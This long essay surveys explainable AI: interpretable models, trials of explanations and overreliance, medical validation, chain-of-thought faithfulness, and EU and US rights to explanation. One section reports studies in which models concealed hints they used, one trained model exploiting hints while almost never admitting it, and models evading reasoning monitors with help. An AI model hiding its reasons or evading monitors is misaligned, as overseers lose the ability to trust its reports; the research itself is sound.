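Rudin blamed the preference for explaining black boxes partly on the assumption that a good model has to be one. The best evidence for this is a competition that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, ran in 2018 with Google and several universities. Contestants received records of people who had applied to borrow against their homes, and had to train a black box to predict who would repay, then explain it. Rudin's team at Duke University found that they did not need a black box and submitted a small readable model about as accurate as the opaque ones they had tried, as Rudin and Joanna Radin recount in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). The organisers gave the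 team a special award, but not first prize.

Rudin and Radin also describe a debate at a machine-learning conference that year. Audience members were asked to imagine that they needed an operation and to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% chance of killing them and a robot with a 2% chance. All but one chose the robot. Rudin asked why the robot had to be a black box, since the choices did not include an interpretable robot with the same 2% risk.

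The metaphor, or at least the assumption that came with it, seems to have affected what people did in the FICO competition. The organisers set a task that followed from the image of a closed box, and most entrants did not look for an alternative, although a workable one existed. The metaphor's effect on the field as a whole is less clear. DARPA listed readable models as one of its three strategies, although it expected them to predict less well. Ribeiro and colleagues gave practical reasons for explaining models from outside: many of the best models were not readable, and a method that works on any model will also work on future ones. A company already using an opaque model can add an explanation in a day, whereas replacing the model may take months. The company may also want to keep its model secret, and Rudin noted that selling a proprietary model makes more money than selling a rule that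 fits on a card.

For tabular data such as loan or arrest records, the black box metaphor and commercial convenience probably both encouraged researchers to explain models that they could have replaced with readable ones. For photographs and text, nobody had a readable model with accuracy comparable to a neural network's, so researchers who wanted to understand those networks had to study the ones they had.

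## 2018 to 2026: whether explanations make decisions safer

Many advocates of explainable AI hope that users who see a bad reason will reject the advice based on it. People with medical knowledge did recognise the mistake in the asthma rule, but they were studying the model before any hospital relied on it. A doctor on a ward works under different conditions, with one patient, a few minutes and a recommendation that is usually right.

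Overall accuracy is a poor test of whether explanations make decisions safer. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 80 cases out of 100, and people accept 70% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. They are right in 66 cases, 56 by accepting right advice and 10 by rejecting wrong advice. Now add an explanation that makes them 10 percentage points more likely to accept any advice. They are right in 64 + 8 = 72 cases, but they catch only 8 of the AI's 20 mistakes instead of 10. If the AI were right only half the time, people would be right in 60 cases with or without the explanation. Experimenters therefore have to measure separately how often people accept wrong advice.

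### House prices, reviews and pneumonia

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

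People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they had understood it, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than other participants did. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and anyone who could see the formula could work out why. Yet in the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who didn't. A repeat with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high gave the same result.

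The last two experiments suggest a reason. When participants estimated every price before hearing of the model, those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. People had probably given the formula attention they would otherwise have given the apartment. This is a problem for Rudin's position, since the model was of the readable kind she recommends. Such a model may still help an auditor who studies it, and the participants were lay people rather than estate agents.

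Earlier studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate, but in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI and 75% for the two together. In such a team, anything that makes people defer to the AI will improve accuracy, though using the AI alone would improve it more.

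Bansal and colleagues, who included LIME's co-inventor Marco Ribeiro, therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence level, and others also saw an explanation. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the recommendation and confidence level were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the influential words highlighted by LIME were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

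Although the averages were flat, explaining the AI's chosen answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and, on beer reviews and law questions, lowered it when the AI was wrong. For the law questions, a researcher had written a short argument for every option, so people who got a wrong recommendation also got a competent argument for it. On book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot those mistakes unaided.

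In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw AI predictions, some from a reasonable model and some from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw saliency maps (heatmaps).

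| | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Reasonable model | +2.9 points |
| Reasonable model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost with the biased model, and that difference could be due to chance. The true gain might be as high as 7 points, but the clinicians would still have done worse than with no AI.

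One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Some clinicians who saw the heatmap still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. Comparing the model's predictions for patients aged 80 or over with their confirmed diagnoses would have exposed the bias without requiring doctors to interpret a heatmap.

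### When checking is cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people weigh whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. Some psychologists instead treat overreliance, which means agreeing with an AI when it is wrong, as a fixed weakness of the human mind. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance in harder mazes but not in easy ones, and in the harder mazes, easier explanations reduced it further. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.

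On this account, an explanation helps if checking it takes less work than doing the task alone. The arguments for the law questions don't meet this condition, because judging an argument takes about as much thought as answering the question. The heatmaps don't meet it either, because the clinician has to work out what highlighted bones imply about a model meant to detect pneumonia.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from a trial at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, and it fits this account. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, with about ten seconds for each. All of them saw the AI's quality score, and half also saw a heatmap marking where the board differed from a faultless one. Accuracy, averaged over good and faulty boards, was 88.6% without heatmaps and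 96.3% with them. Workers could see whether a component was missing just by looking at the marked spot.

The heatmap probably contributed to this large gain by showing where the fault was. That is extra output, which the workers could use without understanding how the network had calculated its score. The same team also asked 113 radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, and heatmaps raised their accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. The groups with and without heatmaps both found 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain came from fewer false alarms.

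In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation. But making GPT-4 reason step by step had also changed its diagnoses, which were right in 80% of cases instead of 75%. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was not significant when the researchers included only the cases that GPT-4 got equally right or wrong in every format.

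The figures for wrong advice are more useful here. They show how often people overruled the AI when it was mistaken:

| Task | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Radiology cases (diagnosis and reasons both wrong) | 69.4% | 69.6% |

Only the factory workers became better at catching errors. The radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes, though the drop may be due to chance. They did better overall because they also rejected less of its good advice. Spitzer and colleagues concluded that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but the last row does not support that conclusion.

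Dermatologists have also done slightly better with explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), an eye-tracking study, compared a plain AI with one that named and marked the features behind its diagnosis. The 76 dermatologists' average accuracy was 79.9% with the plain version and 82.7% with the explanations; 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. All of them judged the same 16 pictures with the plain version first, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the pictures a second time.

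### Pooling the trials

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Adding an explanation to an AI's prediction improved people's accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, based on 7,706 participants. If the standard deviation of people's scores is 10 percentage points, that is a gain of 0.9 points. People who had both the prediction and an explanation did better than people with no AI help by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit came from the prediction.

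Even the 0.09 is probably too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk, 0.11 in the middle group, and 0.05 in those with the lowest risk, where it was not statistically significant. The kind of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for lists of influential features, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but those gaps could be chance. The analysis covered only accuracy in classification tasks, so it does not show whether explanations help people learn or work faster.

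Medical studies have the same weakness. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the heatmap's added gain was not statistically significant. Other studies cannot show whether explanations lead people to follow wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported that improvement, but its participants saw only correct advice, so agreeing with the AI more often could only help, as its authors acknowledge.

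Experiments from 2026 mostly agree with the pooled result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations increased the share of cases where people rightly followed or rightly overruled the AI, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no sign that people had become better at telling good advice from bad. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed people the AI's answer first and then its explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% unaided, 49.8% after they saw the answer and 48.8% after they saw the explanation, while their confidence rose.

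One proposed remedy is to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, recommends prompts such as "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" These reduce overreliance, but Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that in an earlier experiment such prompts also made people reject more good advice, so there was no clear net gain.

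### The argument from medicine

If explanations rarely help people catch errors, one alternative is to do without them and test the system thoroughly. The philosopher Alex London argued for this in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They use both because the drugs work. London argued that insisting on explanations could harm patients if it made systems less accurate, and that regulators should ask for evidence that a system performs reliably in a defined use.

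Medicine has also had convincing explanations for harmful treatments. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack signal a higher risk of death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The reasoning seemed sound, but in 1989 a large American trial found that two of these drugs raised the death rate.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion from the technical side in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). A heatmap shows which part of an X-ray influenced a network's output, but not which feature in that part mattered. Doctors have to guess, and they usually assume it was the feature they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and her colleagues thought explanations could help developers and auditors examine a model's general behaviour. For decisions about individual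 patients, they thought doctors should rely instead on thorough validation in the settings and patient groups for which hospitals will use the model. Jabbour and colleagues' trial two years later supports this view.

A trial covers only the conditions in which it took place. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model that performs well on one hospital's scanner may fail on another's, or after its maker updates it. Drug regulators deal with unexpected problems partly by monitoring patients after approval. Hospitals could monitor models in the same way, but they would find a fault only after it had affected somebody.

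In the pneumonia project, the test records came from the same hospitals as the training records, so a network that predicted lower risk for patients with asthma would have passed validation. A trial that used the model to decide who went home would have exposed the error but endangered patients, whereas reading a list of rules endangered nobody. London's argument is therefore strong against requiring an explanation with every prediction, but weaker against having experts study a model before its release, which costs little compared with a trial.

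The other reply is that people are owed reasons for decisions they may want to dispute. A patient takes lithium voluntarily and for her own benefit, whereas a defendant does not choose his risk score, and a bank refuses a loan for the bank's benefit. If a bank's model is right about 95% of applicants, the bank has a good reason to use it, but a rejected applicant still doesn't know whether she is among the other 5%. If the bank tells her it refused because of two missed payments, she can reply that they belong to someone else with the same name. London was writing about medicine, and the argument does not carry over to decisions like these.

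### When the model explains itself

A chatbot can give reasons and references with its answer, in fluent prose. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how such answers affected 46 physicians in dermatology. The physicians answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

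In cases where the physician had been right and the model wrong, physicians who thought that none of the cited sources supported the model's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought that at least one source did support it kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and no group saw the answers without citations, so the study cannot prove that the citations caused the change. But the pattern is worrying, because a careful professional should check the sources. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reported similar exploratory results. People relied on the AI more when it gave explanations, much of the increase came on questions where it was wrong, and overall accuracy did not change.

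Language models also raise the question of whether the stated reasons are the real ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls written reasoning faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that actually produced the answer. Nobody can yet read that process directly for most answers, so researchers look for inconsistencies in behaviour:

- Plant a hint and see whether the model admits to using it.
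- Ask a question both ways round. If a model answers yes to "Is river A longer than river B?" and also to "Is river B longer than river A?", with a plausible argument each time, at least one argument did not determine the answer.
- Tamper with the reasoning. If a model has written "17 × 6 = 102, plus 9 makes 111", change 102 to 112 and let it continue. A model that uses its written steps should now answer 121. If it still answers 111 without remarking on the error, it may not have needed the steps.

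In the Anthropic study that planted hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 usually did not mention the hints they had used. Both mentioned them less often on harder questions. Their unfaithful reasoning was also longer on average than their faithful reasoning, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to exploit the hints more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, so anyone relying on its written reasoning to detect this kind of cheating would have missed nearly all of it.

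In newer work, "Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild" found that models trained to reason at length before answering are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier tests, including another comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though it used only one kind of hint. It also reports that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor, because what it writes is true but leaves out an important factor. How often this happens varies sharply between model families.

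The hint tests may also make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can use a suggested answer without writing anything down, so it doesn't need to mention the hint, but it may be unable to finish a long calculation without writing out the steps. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025). When the task was hard enough to require written reasoning, models could hide what they were doing only with considerable help, such as detailed instructions on how to hide it. Written reasoning is therefore worth monitoring, but the fact that it doesn't mention a bad motive is weak evidence that the model has none.

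### Faults, disputes and trust

Explanations have been most successful at helping developers find faults. Ribeiro and his colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 suspected that it was relying on snow. After LIME highlighted the parts of each picture that mattered to the prediction, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This was a small test of a fault chosen to be visible, but unlike the hospital clinicians, the students were judging the model, knew how such models go wrong, and could compare several cases.

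There is much less evidence on whether explanations help people dispute wrong decisions. None of these experiments gave reasons to the person affected by a decision and then measured whether more wrong decisions were overturned. Explanations could plausibly help when the reason is a fact the person can check, such as a missed payment, provided that it is the true reason and somebody at the bank has the power to change the result.

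Explanations often increase people's trust, which helps a company that wants customers to accept its product. But a hospital needs doctors to catch the product's errors, and an explanation that makes them trust good and bad advice equally doesn't protect patients when the model is wrong. A confidence figure that matches how often the model is right can help a doctor judge when to be careful. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, showing people a confidence figure improved accuracy as much as showing them both the figure and an explanation.

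## 2016 to 2026: the right to an explanation in privacy and credit law

Explanations rarely help people catch an AI's mistakes, but an applicant a bank has turned down wants one so they can dispute the refusal. In April 2016, a few months before DARPA's call for explainable AI, the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Researchers soon disagreed about whether it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and the EU's highest court settled the main point only in 2025.

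### What the GDPR requires

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation that obtains someone's personal data to disclose whether it uses the data to make certain automated decisions. If it does, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences for the person. Article 13 applies when the data come from the person, and Article 14 when they come from somewhere else. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later, along with a copy of their data.

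Article 22 defines the decisions in question as those based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them about as seriously, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. People have the right not to be subject to such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract with them, a law authorises it, or they have explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

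The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71, not in these articles. Recitals are numbered passages in which the legislators gave their reasons, and this one lists safeguards that should accompany automated decisions, including the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights on their own.

### Does the right exist, and would it help?

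Two Oxford researchers, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016) that EU law would create a right to an explanation. They expected the right to cause large problems for industry and saw it as a reason for computer scientists to design models that people could understand.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). The European Parliament had wanted to put a right to explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it in the recital, and the three writers took this to be deliberate. They also distinguished a general account of how a system works from the reasons for one decision. Article 13 requires an organisation to provide information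 when it collects the data, before it has decided anything, so that information can only be general. Because Article 15 uses the same words, they argued that it requires no more.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles thought the distinction between explaining a system and explaining one of its decisions did not hold in practice. If a bank scores applicants with a table of points, an applicant who has the table and her own data can work out her score, so a full explanation of the system also explains her score. In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), they argued that information is "meaningful" only if it helps a person exercise her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

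Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that the right would do much good even if it existed. The subtitle of their *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) calls it "probably not the remedy you are looking for". The right would cover only fully automated decisions, companies could cite trade secrets, and most people lack the time and expertise to use it. An explanation of one refusal also cannot show whether a bank refuses women more often than men, because that requires comparing many cases. Edwards and Veale put more hope in other GDPR tools, such as impact assessments before a system goes into use and certification by outsiders.

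That last objection applies however courts read Article 15. A right that each person must exercise alone is a poor way to find a fault that affects thousands of people, though it may still work well for discovering that a bank has confused one applicant with another.

### France: no decision without control

France's Constitutional Council dealt with opacity more strictly, though only for public authorities. In Decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, it upheld, on several conditions, a law that let the administration make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The authority must understand the algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm processed their case. The authority may not rely on an algorithm alone if legal secrecy prevents it from disclosing how the algorithm works, or if the algorithm can revise its own rules without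 the authority's control and approval.

The restriction on self-revising algorithms does not rule out neural networks. An authority can train one, freeze its weights and approve the result, and the network will then not revise itself. The restriction would rule out a simple table of points that updated itself every month without anyone approving the changes, even though anyone could read the table. The duty to explain in detail how the algorithm treated the person is what excludes an opaque network, since the authority's own staff could not do that by reading the weights.

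### SCHUFA: who owes the explanation

Banks often buy credit scores from another company, which makes it unclear who has to explain a refusal. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank negative information about a woman called OQ in the court papers, and the bank refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, calling these a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

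A court in Wiesbaden noticed that this would leave OQ unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) closed this gap in December 2023 by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (CJEU, 2023).

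The ruling depends on how banks use the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, and Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of this finding. If a bank treats the score as one consideration among many and often departs from it, the agency can argue that the score is not a decision.

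### Dun & Bradstreet: what counts as an explanation

The CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit.

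The Vienna court enforcing CK's right to information appointed an expert to say what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. The expert said CK should get the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

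The CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court added that a company must explain its calculation even when the calculation is complicated.

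An invented formula shows why. Suppose that an agency calculates the chance that a customer will pay as

1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = 3.2 − 0.9m − 2u

Here m is the number of missed payments and u is the share of her credit limit that she uses. A customer with two missed payments who uses 80% of her limit has z = −0.2, which gives a chance of 45%. If the phone company requires 60%, it refuses her. With one missed payment, she would have had z = 0.7 and a chance of 67%. Few customers could work this out from the formula, and they would also need to know the 60% threshold. The company could give her the information she needs by saying, "With one missed payment instead of two, you would have got the contract."

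The Court itself suggested this kind of statement when it held that the Vienna court could accept an account of how much the result would have changed with different data. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed this kind of counterfactual explanation in 2017. The ruling supports Selbst and Powles's view that the right exists, since the Court also reasoned that people cannot contest a decision they do not understand.

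But a short explanation is harder to check than a formula, and CK had good reason to distrust what the agency told her. The Court responded by requiring a company that thinks the information contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access wherever it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

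This division of labour is sensible because a judge with an expert can use a formula that would be useless to CK. But it helps CK only if she goes to an authority or a court, and her case had already taken years over a phone contract worth €10 a month.

### Proposals to amend the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would replace Article 22's wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the provision would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

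The three exceptions would stay the same, so the new wording probably matters less than a clause the Commission added, which would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, a regulator can argue that a bank with loan officers does not need to let a machine decide alone, and the clause would defeat that argument. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention and to contest the decision.

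The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have changed their position on this. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of their first compromise text left out the change to Article 22. A draft from June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), seems to restore the language of a right but keeps the point that an automated decision is not ruled out just because a human could make it. It does not change Article 15, the basis of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

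The Commission also wanted companies to be able to refuse, or charge for, requests from people who abuse the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data", which could affect people who ask for explanations. A bank might use this against an applicant who is concerned about her loan rather than her privacy, although she could reply that the CJEU regards contesting a decision as the main purpose of the right to this information. The June draft would require signs of an abusive intention, such as an offer to withdraw the request in return for some benefit.

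None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament is expected to agree its own in February. The two must then negotiate, and the 2016 text applies until they finish.

### American refusal notices

In 1976, the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The original 1974 act banned discrimination in lending by sex and marital status, and the amendment extended the ban to race, religion and other grounds. The Senate committee behind the amendment expected that having to give reasons would make it harder for lenders to discriminate, and would help applicants correct mistakes and learn how to improve their chances.

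Regulation B, which implements the act, requires a statement that is "specific" and gives the "principal reason(s)", as quoted in WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements* (2022). A lender may not tell an applicant only that she fell short of the required score or did not meet its internal standards. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or a computer made the decision.

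In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, issued *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022). It said that lenders must give specific reasons for their credit decisions even if their models are too complex for them to identify the reasons, and that they may not use a model that prevents them from complying. In a footnote, the Bureau warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders had to be able to check that the approximation was accurate, which might be impossible with less interpretable models. Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022) quotes the Bureau's observation that law-abiding companies had long used advanced methods and still explained their decisions.

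The circular is no longer in force. The CFPB withdrew it along with 66 other guidance documents, and the Bureau's *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the withdrawal to 12 May 2025. Russell Vought, then running the Bureau, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that staff should not enforce or rely on the documents during a review, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*.

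The circular interpreted the act and Regulation B, so its withdrawal changed neither. A lender that cannot give specific reasons still breaks the law, and applicants can still sue. But lenders have less reason to expect the Bureau to pursue them, and they no longer have a well-founded official warning about post-hoc explanations.

### One refused loan under both systems

Suppose that an online lender scores applicants on five things and lends to anyone with at least 600 points. One applicant gets 490.

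| Factor | Her points | Average among people who only just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Two missed payments in the past year | 90 | 150 |
| Uses 85% of her credit card limits | 80 | 130 |
| Income | 170 | 160 |
| Eight months in her job | 85 | 100 |
| Age of her oldest account | 65 | 65 |
| Total | 490 | 605 |

In the United States, the official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender find the principal reasons for rejecting an applicant by comparing her with people who only just passed and listing the factors on which she fell furthest behind. She might be 60 points behind on missed payments, 50 on card balances and 15 on time in her job. Within 30 days, the lender must send her the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The notice might list "missed payments; high card balances compared with limits; short time in current job". It does not have to include the points or explain how a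 factor counted against her. If the lender used a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied it, and she can get a free copy and dispute any errors.

If the lender is in Austria and no human takes part in the decision, it must tell her about the automated scoring when it collects her data. After the refusal she can ask for an explanation, and the lender normally has a month to reply. It could answer:

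"We used your payment record, card balances, income, time in your job and age of your oldest account. You needed 600 points and had 490. With no missed payments you would have had 560. With card balances below 30% of your limits you would have had 540. With both, you would have had 610 and we would have lent to you."

She can also ask for a member of staff to look at the case again.

Suppose the missed payments belong to someone else with the same name. Either document lets her spot the mistake, but correcting it raises her score only to 560. The American applicant may then apply again and be refused a second time, while the Austrian applicant knows that she must also pay down her cards. This advantage is not guaranteed, because the CJEU held only that such a statement could be enough and did not require every company to provide one.

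The American applicant is better off in another respect, because she would get the same notice even if a loan officer made the decision and used the score as only one consideration. In that case, the Austrian applicant might have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. Other EU laws partly fill this gap. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation of some decisions involving a high-risk system. A 2023 consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers ask for an explanation and a human review whenever a lender's credit check involves automated processing.

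A lender that uses a neural network has no table of points, but it can still write the Austrian letter by changing the applicant's data and running the network again to see how the result changes. The American notice is harder to get right because the lender has to rank the factors, and LIME and SHAP may rank them differently.

### Fair procedure or the image of a box

Judging by their history, these duties owe little to the black box metaphor. Since 1978, French law has given people the right to know and dispute the reasoning behind automated processing when its results are used against them. The EU's 1995 data protection directive, which the GDPR replaced, already contained a right to know "the logic involved" in automated decisions. The American duty dates from 1976 and applies equally to decisions made by human loan officers. All three laws rest on an idea much older than computers, that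 people should hear the reasons for a decision against them and have a chance to answer.

The courts' remedies do not follow from the black box metaphor either. The Vienna expert's list came close to disclosing the system's inner workings, but the CJEU rejected a formula as an explanation and asked for reasons that a customer could use. The phrase "black box" appears in its judgment only in the Vienna court's questions, where it refers to a possible solution in which the judges would see the secret information and CK would not.

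The metaphor influenced publicity more than the law. The CFPB (2022) put "black-box credit models" in the title of its press release about the circular, although the duty the circular described was 46 years old. The French restriction on self-revising algorithms is the only rule discussed here that machine learning clearly prompted. It addresses a real difficulty, because an authority cannot answer for rules that change without its knowledge.

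## 2018 to 2026: opacity and transparency in the EU AI Act

The phrase "black box" appeared in the papers that led to the EU's AI Act, though it had little influence on privacy and credit law. The Act, adopted in June 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places most of its requirements on high-risk systems. These are systems with a listed sensitive use, such as credit scoring or recruitment, or systems in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the Act, the party that develops a system is its provider, and the party that uses it is the deployer. If a bank buys a scoring program from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

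### From "black box" to "opacity"

In 2018 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, appointed a group of outside experts on AI. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) accepted that people cannot always explain why a model produced a particular output, and called these cases "black box" algorithms. For these, the experts recommended keeping records of what the system did, letting auditors examine it, and telling people plainly what it can and cannot do. None of this requires understanding the model's internal workings. Like DARPA, the experts assumed that a more explainable system might be less accurate.

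The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out options for a law and put "opaque decision-making" first in its list of risks. It also named four features of AI that can make existing law hard to enforce: opacity ("black box-effect"), complexity, unpredictability and partly autonomous behaviour. The Commission was mainly worried about proof. An authority might be unable to check how a company had reached a decision, and so whether the company had broken the law. Somebody harmed by the decision might be unable to get the evidence for a court case.

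The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal's recital on transparency described "the opacity that may make certain AI systems incomprehensible" to people, but did not use the black box metaphor. The metaphor returned in September 2022, when the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people claim compensation. The introduction to that proposal calls opacity "the so-called 'black box' effect", but the directive's recitals mention opacity without the metaphor.

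| Document | Wording | What it was meant to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics guidelines, 2019 | "black box" algorithms | Why some outputs have no explanation |
| White Paper, 2020 | opacity ("black box-effect") | Why the law is hard to enforce |
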